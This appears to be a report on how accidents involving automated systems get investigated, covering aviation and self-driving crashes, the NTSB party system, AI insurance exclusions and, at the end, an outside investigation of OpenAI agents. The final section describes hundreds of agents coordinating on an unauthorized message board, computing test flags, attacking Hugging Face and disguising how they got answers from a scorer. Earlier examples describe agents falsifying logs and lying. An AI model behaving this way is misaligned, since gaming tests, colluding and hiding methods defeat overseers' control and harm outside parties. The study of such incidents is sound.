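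Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors. They included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, its reliance on a single sensor and the lack of information about MCAS in the manuals. The report also listed a badly calibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's coordination. Boeing had been right about some of the causes but had said little about its own. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, which helps explain why the manuals left it out.

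Investigators never agreed about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's accident bureau concluded in December 2022 that MCAS had made the plane unrecoverable. The NTSB accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that proper handling "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane", as Aviation Week quotes it. The pilots had switched off the stabilizer's motor, as Boeing instructed, but left the engines near takeoff thrust. The plane was then going too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand, and when they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

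Under international rules, a country that takes part in another country's investigation can comment on the draft report, and the lead country must then either revise the report or attach the comments. The NTSB took the "unusual step" of publishing its comments itself because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out (NTSB, 2022). The comments were mostly about the crew's performance, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022). A month later, the NTSB objected to several more findings (NTSB, 2023). Among other things, the Ethiopian bureau blamed the sensor's failure on electrical problems dating from the plane's manufacture, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

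Both governments had something at stake. The Ethiopian state owns the airline, and the factual errors that the NTSB listed all seemed to shift blame from Ethiopians to Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. Boeing is one of the largest US exporters, and a US agency had certified the plane. But investigators from France, home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus, also faulted the crew's actions, so national loyalty doesn't easily explain the NTSB's position. The NTSB had also criticized the American side in 2019, when it sent the FAA seven recommendations based on weaknesses it had found in the safety assessments behind MCAS (NTSB).

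### Uber's test crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes the city's police chief as saying soon afterward that Uber "would likely not be at fault". Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's status.

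The evidence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contradicted the operator's account. The tablet's logs contained no activity just before the crash, and her phone had been streaming a video for the whole trip. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

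The software also performed badly. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

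The software recognized that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had designed it to wait one second in such situations, to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, it still did not brake hard, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking that would only soften an impact. A rough calculation suggests how much this mattered. If the car was doing 43 mph (63 feet per second) at that point, it was about 73 feet from Herzberg. Braking immediately at the system's limit of 0.71 g, or 22.9 feet per second squared, would have reduced its speed to:

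√(63² − 2 × 22.9 × 73) ≈ 25 feet per second, or about 17 mph

The car actually hit her at 39 mph. Brakes take a moment to respond, so 17 mph is optimistic, but the difference would still have been large.

Uber had also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo ran simulations and reported that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Volvo had an interest in that result, but the British organization Thatcham Research then recreated the crash on a closed track, using a standard Volvo and a moving dummy that pushed a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. An outsider could check Volvo's finding because anyone can buy the car.

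The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacent operators as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had removed a second employee from each car and rarely checked video of the remaining employee. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chair, called the collision "the last link in a long chain", as quoted in Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

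A critic writing for Visual Expert found this ranking surprising, because the NTSB had accepted research showing that people become less vigilant after monitoring automation for even a short time. Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times without a crash. If most people would lose concentration in her position, Uber's decision to rely on one person's attention looks more like the main cause. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, which broke a clear company rule and is not how most operators lose attention.

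Prosecutors treated Uber and its driver, Vasquez, differently. In March 2019 they said that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### What Cruise left out in 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then pulled over toward the curb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

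Cruise's first public account emphasized the human driver, who had fled, and the taxi's quick braking. Both points were accurate, but the account omitted that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging when the company met officials the day after the crash. Cruise tried to play the full video in several meetings, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and no employee pointed out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, not a deliberate plan to mislead them.

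Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of what Cruise wrote, and in November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report to influence a federal safety investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Engineers working with the law firm found that the dragging occurred because the taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after side impacts. Investigators could not have found that mistake by examining only the part of the crash that Cruise first described.

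### Air India flight 171

The dispute over Air India flight 171 was still open in late 2026. The Boeing 787 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025, killing 260 people. Both fuel control switches had moved to "CUTOFF", which starved the engines, according to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026). According to a July 2025 summary of the cockpit recording by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, one pilot asked the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he did not.

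Many commentators concluded that one of the pilots had moved the switches. Pilots' groups and the family of the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal, objected, and his father asked India's Supreme Court for a separate inquiry. In July 2026 the government said investigators had found nothing wrong with the switches' locking mechanism but were still examining the larger unit containing the switches, at its manufacturer's site in Seattle (IANS (2026), in *Air India Crash*). A working lock makes accidental movement less likely, but the finding doesn't rule out an electrical fault elsewhere or show who moved the switches if a person did.

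Each side wants some control over the evidence. The Federation of Indian Pilots asked investigators to consider findings by a US firm (Jain (2026), in *Air India Crash*). The government agreed that the federation could submit material, but investigators said the law absolutely prohibited them from giving cockpit recordings to an outside committee or the public (The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026)). The investigators had also run four simulation tests that one of the petitioners requested. They promised the court a sealed draft report in early October. On November 18 the government said the investigation was nearly finished and asked for another two to three weeks (Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026)).

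### The moral crumple zone

Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the instruments the operators relied on misled them. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, the press blamed the computer. Technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of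 inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer before the overdoses became public. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicized accidents, when people assign blame before investigators have finished.

Her theory fits the Tempe crash fairly well. Within days, the police chief discussed charges against Vasquez and doubted that Uber was at fault, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The theory explains why public attention settled on her. But a moral crumple zone requires misplaced blame, and Vasquez may have deserved some of the blame because she had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road.

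Pilots took much of the early blame in the 737 MAX case for failing to counter a program they hadn't known about, but after the second crash the public turned on Boeing. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told AviationPros that Boeing "got hammered" and deserved to. A second similar accident is hard to blame on one crew, especially when both planes recorded the same false sensor readings and nose-down commands.

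Cruise had nobody in its own car to blame, so it blamed the driver of another car. Elish had also anticipated this response when she discussed Google, which blamed human drivers for nearly all the accidents in its published records on self-driving cars. She suggested that Google's cars might have contributed to the many rear-end collisions by driving more cautiously than people expected.

In a more recent case, the person most directly involved was a remote worker rather than a driver. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped on January 12, 2026, for a school bus that was picking up children. The taxi sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop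 arms were still out.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes to the NTSB a conclusion it hadn't reached. The NTSB had published only preliminary facts and was still investigating the cause. A remote worker did make a mistake, but Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars when the company recalled its vehicles in December, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall was a software update for 3,067 vehicles, so Waymo believed that software was part of the problem. To judge how much remote workers contributed, investigators would need to know how often the cars had requested help in the other cases and what answers the workers gave.

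Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so human drivers are not perfect either. But unlike those drivers' individual mistakes, a mistake in Waymo's software can recur in every car that runs it.

### How the NTSB's party system works

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport, according to its publication *The Party System*. It can't employ an expert on every engine, aircraft and braking system, so under the *party system* it invites organizations with relevant expertise to help collect the facts.

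The parties to an airline crash investigation usually include the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers and the pilots' union. Only the FAA has a right to take part, and only in aviation cases. The form other parties sign calls participation "a privilege" (NTSB). A party must send employees with technical knowledge and may not send anyone who holds a legal position, is pursuing a lawsuit, or represents claimants or insurers. AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007) adds that company media staff can't attend the progress meetings either, although a company may consult such people outside the meetings.

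The parties have a large role early in an investigation and a small one at the end:

| Stage | What the parties do | What the NTSB keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Supply engineers, documents and test equipment, and join specialist groups | Chooses the parties, leads each group and controls the evidence |
| Writing up the facts | Check the groups' reports for errors | Decides what the factual record contains |
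| Analysis | Stay out of it, but may file their own proposed findings | Writes the analysis and the draft report |
| Probable cause | Have no vote, but may later ask for reconsideration | Five board members vote |

The president nominates the NTSB's board members and the Senate confirms them. The agency belongs to neither the Department of Transportation nor the FAA (NTSB, 2024), so it can criticize both. It publishes the parties' proposed findings, which lets readers compare each company's preferred explanation with the official one.

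The NTSB may suspend or remove a party that withholds information, according to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw. It may also share one party's confidential information with the others (CustomsMobile), so an airline or a union can look for mistakes in the manufacturer's account.

Federal law bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB report in a civil lawsuit for damages over the accident. But NTSB regulations treat investigators' factual reports separately, and courts generally admit those. A victim's lawyer can therefore use the investigators' measurements, but has to find an expert to interpret them because the board's opinion about the cause is inadmissible. This gives manufacturers less reason to dispute the board's analysis, though a damaging conclusion can still hurt their sales.

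Victims and their families can't be parties to the investigation. Lawline's *Who Gets to Talk*, a course for lawyers, points out that they may have the greatest interest in learning what went wrong. Excluding them helps keep litigation out of the investigation, but it is one-sided, because a manufacturer's engineers can examine the wreckage in the first week and later work for the company the families are suing.

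No party to the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash represented Vasquez. The parties were Uber, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transportation department, whereas pilots usually have a union to represent them. The NTSB named her conduct as the probable cause and failings by Uber, her employer, as contributing factors. It also severely criticized Uber and Arizona, so this doesn't prove that Uber's participation influenced the result, but none of the parties had a strong interest in defending her.

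### The system's record

The NTSB asked the research organization RAND to examine how it worked. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow et al., 1999), the resulting report, concluded that companies facing lawsuits over an accident have a conflict of interest when they help investigate it. The problem is worst in complex accidents, where the NTSB depends most on a manufacturer's knowledge. The report also found that NTSB staff were overworked, and it recommended that the agency make more use of independent experts from universities and government laboratories.

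An investigation that ended the same year supports both the critics and the defenders. USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, after its rudder suddenly swung to one side. Boeing argued, in line with its own interest, that a pilot had probably pushed the wrong pedal and held it down, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder. After more than four years, the NTSB concluded that a valve had most likely jammed and reversed the pilots' command. But according to the journalist Bill Adair's book *The Mystery of Flight 427*, a Boeing engineer first noticed that the valve could reverse, while studying data from a test of it. If the NTSB had excluded Boeing, it might have taken longer to find this, or missed it.

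The NTSB has punished several parties for breaking its rules:

- In January 2011 it removed American Airlines from an investigation because the airline's technicians had downloaded data from a flight recorder before handing it over.
- In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company kept publishing its own interpretation of incomplete data. Tesla said it had chosen to leave.
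- In June 2024 it sanctioned Boeing after an executive gave reporters nonpublic information about a panel that had blown off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, and speculated about the cause. Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information that investigators gathered, and could not question other participants at a hearing.

After the Mountain View crash, Tesla stressed that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for six seconds before it hit a concrete barrier, and that the driver had a clear view of the barrier. The NTSB later found that Tesla's Autopilot system had steered the car toward the barrier and that the car had sped up in the last few seconds. Its statement of probable cause named both the steering and the driver's distraction, probably by a game on his phone. The facts Tesla published were accurate but supported only the part of this finding about the driver. Tesla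 later stressed the driver's inattention in *Benavides v. Tesla* too.

The ban on commenting during an investigation reduces this kind of selective disclosure, but it also keeps useful information from the public for a year or more. Removing a company as punishment also deprives the NTSB of its expertise. The threat of removal works mainly because a removed company loses early access to the evidence and must still answer subpoenas.

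Defenders of the system argue that only manufacturers fully understand their machines. That is a good reason to let them explain a design and help with tests, but a poor reason to let them choose which tests matter or interpret the results. The NTSB divides the work roughly this way. This arrangement did not stop the board from concluding in 2025 that Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers had caused the Alaska Airlines accident.

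### The conditions that make it work

The party system depends on several things that have little to do with the parties themselves:

| Condition | What it contributes | Where it has fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory recorders | A record that no party chose to make | The Alaska Airlines voice recorder overwrote the accident after two hours |
| Subpoena power | A company that withdraws must still produce evidence | Boeing had no record of who removed the panel's bolts |
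| Legal separation from blame | Engineers and operators can speak more freely | Prosecutors can still bring their own case, as they did against Vasquez |
| Permanent expert staff | Investigators can challenge a manufacturer's explanation | Major investigations usually take at least a year |
| Physical wreckage | Evidence that investigators can seize, preserve and test | Broken parts seldom reveal why software made a decision |

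Recorders are most useful when an operator and a manufacturer give conflicting accounts. The car's logs and cameras disproved Vasquez's story about the tablet, and the same logs revealed Uber's one-second delay. Once investigators had the data, neither she nor Uber could have withheld the parts that hurt them. The Air India recorders captured the switches moving, but the preliminary findings didn't identify what moved them.

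An investigator also needs to be independent of the authority that approved the machine. India's accident bureau and its aviation regulator are under the same ministry, so the captain's father has a reasonable argument for an outside inquiry even if the bureau has done its work well. The NTSB was in a similar position until Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s.

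Expert investigations are slow, and automated vehicles change quickly. The safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report on Waymo's school bus incidents to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Meanwhile the cars kept running, and the NTSB added another illegal pass, from March 25, to its investigation (Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes, as it did for MCAS's safety assessments, but it can't order a company to follow them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can demand a recall, and it had opened its own inquiry after finding a media report about a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*).

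Wreckage gives investigators an independence from the manufacturer that rules can't fully replace. Once an agency has locked away a bent valve or a burned switch, the manufacturer can't alter it, and several laboratories can examine it.

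## Insurers as investigators of AI losses

Insurers also investigate accidents, mainly to decide whether they must pay and whether someone else should pay them back. They see losses at many companies and can make cooperation a condition of payment. But how much an insurer pays often depends on what its investigators conclude about the cause, so they have a stake in the answer too.

### What the cause decides

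Companies buy separate policies for different kinds of loss:

| Policy | What it usually covers | How the cause of an AI failure could matter |
|---|---|---|
| General liability, including products | Accidental injury to people or damage to property | The insurer may argue that harm from a deliberate design or target was no accident |
| Technology errors and omissions, a kind of professional liability | Customers' financial losses from faulty software or services | Little, if the loss is an injury or property damage, which these policies often exclude |
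| Cyber | Data breaches, hacking and the resulting downtime | An agent that used a valid password may not count as an intruder |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against managers over their decisions and statements | The claim may depend on what executives knew about the agent |

After paying for a loss, an insurer can often take over its policyholder's claim against whoever caused it, which is called *subrogation*. It gets no better claim than the policyholder had, so a liability cap in a supply contract generally limits the insurer too.

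### A $5 million claim under two diagnoses

Suppose the medicines that spoiled in the refrigeration example were worth $5 million instead of $10 million, and the drugmaker had insured them. Its insurer pays the $5 million, then sues the warehouse and the developer. The cap in the developer's terms doesn't limit this claim.

The warehouse has a liability policy for goods in its care, with a $100,000 deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself). The developer has a product liability policy with a $2 million deductible. Each company owes only the part of the loss that matches its share of the fault, and can afford to pay it.

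If the court accepts a diagnosis of misalignment, it assigns 80% of the fault to the developer and 20% to the warehouse for muting the alarm. If it accepts misconfiguration, it assigns all the fault to the warehouse. The final costs, with and without AI exclusions in the two liability policies, would be:

| Who pays in the end | Misalignment | Misconfiguration | Misalignment, AI excluded | Misconfiguration, AI excluded |
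|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugmaker's insurer | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Warehouse | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Warehouse's insurer | $900,000 | $4.9 million | $0 | $0 |
| Developer | $2 million | $0 | $4 million | $0 |
| Developer's insurer | $2 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without exclusions, the warehouse pays the same amount either way, and its insurer has $4 million at stake in proving that the model was at fault. Exclusions shift that stake to the warehouse, which may be less able to pay for reruns and experts.

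The drugmaker's insurer recovers its money under either diagnosis, so it would probably focus on proving the muted alarm, which is cheapest to prove. It would have a strong reason to examine the developer's training only if the warehouse couldn't pay. If the warehouse's insurer settled with the drugmaker first and then pursued the developer, the investigation could cost more than it recovered because of a $300,000 cap in the supply contract.

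It is unclear whether any insurer has yet used subrogation against an AI developer over an agent's misconduct. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, but over its own loss. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a claimant to challenge a settlement she had already signed, and that it drafted many court filings for her.

### The AI exclusions of 2026

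Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover AI losses that nobody had priced. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

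- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate product liability coverage.

All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The refrigeration agent would probably meet that definition because it wrote a false log, while a simple thermostat would not.

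*The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (The Legal Intelligencer, 2026) explains that courts read "arising out of" broadly and require only some causal connection. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay whether the agent misbehaved because of its training, its target or a bad setting. It would need to show that generative AI was involved, but could leave others to work out why the agent misbehaved.

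W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes it as applying to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse, the exclusion also applies to demands to investigate or monitor AI risks. A company with this exclusion might have to pay for investigating an AI loss as well as for the loss itself.

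Nobody seems to know how common these exclusions are. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Jergler he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The insurance broker Gallagher has seen CG 40 47 begin to appear on policies (*What construction companies should know*). But most insurers still didn't mention AI in their policies in September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

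Insurers reasonably worry about losses that arrive together. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of claims instead of one. Insurers also have little loss history to use in setting prices. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports that a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits found mostly deepfakes and copyright disputes, and that companies that merely use AI barely appeared in it.

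### Meta and the meaning of "accident"

Even if a policy has no AI exclusion, an insurer can argue that a company chose the conduct that caused the harm. Thousands of lawsuits allege that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. In February 2026 a Delaware judge, applying California law, ruled that Meta's general liability insurers did not have to pay for its defense. The policies covered accidents, and the lawsuits alleged only intentional conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2026).

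Meta argued that it had not intended the harm. The judge instead asked whether Meta had intended the design, and then whether a further, unforeseen event had caused the harm. Carlton Fields' *No Accident, No Duty to Defend* reports that the judge found no such event, because the alleged addiction followed from a design meant to maximize use. Meta appealed in June (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026)).

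Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026) criticizes the ruling. The law firm points out that every product is designed intentionally, and that most courts still treat unintended harm from an intentional act as an accident.

If other courts follow the ruling, a deployer could lose its coverage when misconduct is attributed to flawed incentives. The lender in the debt-collection example chose its 30% recovery target, so its insurer could call the agent's threats a predictable result of a business decision. The lender would answer that the agent's lie was the unforeseen event. A diagnosis of misalignment would then help the lender more in disputes with both its insurer and the developer.

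Plaintiffs face a similar difficulty. The Raines call their son's death the predictable result of OpenAI's deliberate design choices, which strengthens their case but could also give OpenAI's insurers a reason not to pay. Adding a negligence claim may not help, because the Delaware judge looked past such labels to the conduct alleged, according to Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*.

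### Policies written for AI failures

Some insurers sell the AI coverage that others are removing. Munich Re offers AI policies, and the startup Armilla sells one with insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Armilla's policy could pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Settling such a claim requires reliable measurements of accuracy before and after the drop, but nobody has to establish why it happened.

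ElevenLabs, a supplier of AI voice agents, has bought a policy that covers made-up answers and unauthorized actions, according to Barnes & Thornburg. The coverage relies on certification under AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for the safety, security and reliability of agents. A company that both certifies agents and arranges their insurance has a reason to test them carefully if it shares the losses, but a reason to be lenient if it earns its money mainly from selling policies.

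Another startup, Harbor, raised $10 million to monitor its clients' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). Harbor could have its own record of what an agent did, which would be useful in a case like the PocketOS deletion. But if its monitor failed to block the action, Harbor would also be investigating its own product.

### Breach investigations without a written report

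Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because insurers have for years paid for investigations of failures in other companies' computers. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others involved in these investigations.

After a data breach, a lawyer usually hires the technical investigators so that their work is covered by legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, or by a related rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In 2020, however, a court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its breach. Other rulings have since narrowed the protection further (Dissent, 2025, *Privilege Under Pressure*).

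Many lawyers responded by avoiding written reports that they might have to hand over. About half of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and went without them in at least 75% afterward. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

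The surviving reports are a biased sample. Lawyers were more likely to want a report if the company's security had been good than if it had been terrible. They also edited what investigators wrote. One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs, and several kept recommendations out, since a client that ignored a written recommendation would look careless after a second breach.

Insurers "virtually never" received written findings, although they were often paying for the investigation. Many settled for phone calls with the lawyers, which one insurer compared to "a game of telephone". They accepted this because a damaging report could increase the cost of a lawsuit that they also insured, and because demanding reports might lose them customers. Some did insist on written reports, especially for claims worth millions of dollars.

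The interviews took place between 2020 and 2022, when practices were already changing. The researchers didn't interview companies' general counsels, who might have described the benefits differently. But the lawyers they did interview had little reason to invent a habit that makes them look bad, and investigators and insurers described it too.

The same habit could do more damage in AI cases. A breach investigator mostly reads existing logs, which privilege doesn't hide. Finding out why an agent lied usually takes new experiments, and a lawyer who fears the results can decide not to order them. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigators' work from use in lawsuits while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence. For AI, that evidence would have to include the transcript and the results of every rerun.

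### Merck and the NotPetya attack

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies in at least 64 countries. It infected about 10,000 computers at the drugmaker Merck within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed over $1.4 billion from its property insurers, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023).

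Merck's insurance policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack, and most of the insurers refused to pay. Merck disputed that attribution.

The courts never decided who was right. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court ruled that the exclusion didn't apply to this kind of attack. The trial court had pointed out that insurers had not changed their old wording despite knowing about cyberattacks. By the time of the appellate ruling, many insurers had settled, leaving $699 million in dispute. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar $100 million dispute with Zurich in 2022.

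Kroll's diagnosis served its client's interests but was probably correct, since the American and British governments also blamed Russia. The diagnosis still didn't save the insurers any money in court. An insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a vague exclusion can leave it paying for both an expensive investigation and the claim. The 2026 AI exclusions are broad enough to avoid much of that risk.

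In 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies and to agree with customers beforehand on how to attribute an attack. AI insurance policies could similarly specify who will diagnose a failure and which tests will count.

### Insurers as private regulators

The case for relying on insurers is that they lose money when their customers are careless. They can inspect a company before covering it, charge more for dangerous practices and learn from thousands of claims. In the 19th century, American boiler insurers sent engineers to look for defects that could cause explosions. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) quotes a similar hope that cyber insurers would mine their data to recommend better security.

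Schwarcz and colleagues call the evidence that this has happened "quite limited". One underwriter told them that after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, the company rebuilt its pricing model from the underwriter's own understanding "and not from real data". Some insurers didn't know how to read the forensic reports they received.

AI underwriters may start with even less. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). Her company benefits from that finding, but cyber controls would do little to stop an agent that has permission to act and then lies about what it did.

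Exclusions also weaken the case for insurers as regulators, because an insurer that won't pay for AI failures has little reason to prevent or investigate them. The largest developers may also escape insurers' scrutiny by paying claims themselves. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle legal claims, because insurers were reluctant to offer enough coverage.

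### When one insurer covers both companies

An insurer that covers both the developer and the deployer pays no matter which of them is at fault, and it generally can't use subrogation against its own policyholder for the loss it insured. It may still not be neutral, because the two policies will rarely have the same terms.

In the $5 million example, a single insurer covering both the warehouse and the developer would pay $2.9 million for misalignment and $4.9 million for misconfiguration. It would save $2 million by blaming the model, because the developer has the larger deductible. If both deductibles were $100,000 and the warehouse's policy paid at most $1 million, misalignment would cost the insurer $4.8 million and misconfiguration only $1 million, so it would prefer to blame the alarm.

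If an insurer also covers 500 other warehouses that use the same model, it needs to know whether the model falsifies logs, so that it can raise prices or require separate alarms. This gives it a better reason to find the true cause than either the developer or the deploying firm has. But publishing the finding would help anyone with a claim against those warehouses or the developer, so the insurer would have good reason to keep it private.

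## Outside investigators: the access and independence they need

Insurers rarely publish what they learn about an AI failure, but in August 2026 three outside researchers published what they had learned inside OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. OpenAI had invited them, so their work is a good test of how much outsiders can establish when a developer cooperates.

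### Six days at OpenAI

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym hacking test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

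OpenAI planned for two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a much broader set covering agents that had used the unauthorized message board, for a total of about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

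To find out whether transcripts were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other investigators could use the same check whenever they have two sets of records that should match. OpenAI supplied both sets in this case, and the check would be stronger if they came from different companies.

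### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to compute any task's flag, the secret string that proved success. They didn't simply submit the computed flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the computed flag.

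This helps explain why METR, unlike OpenAI's technical report, treated learning about the scorer as the main motive for the attack. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that already have the answer and want to disguise how they got it, so a developer would also have to protect the scorer and the transcripts.

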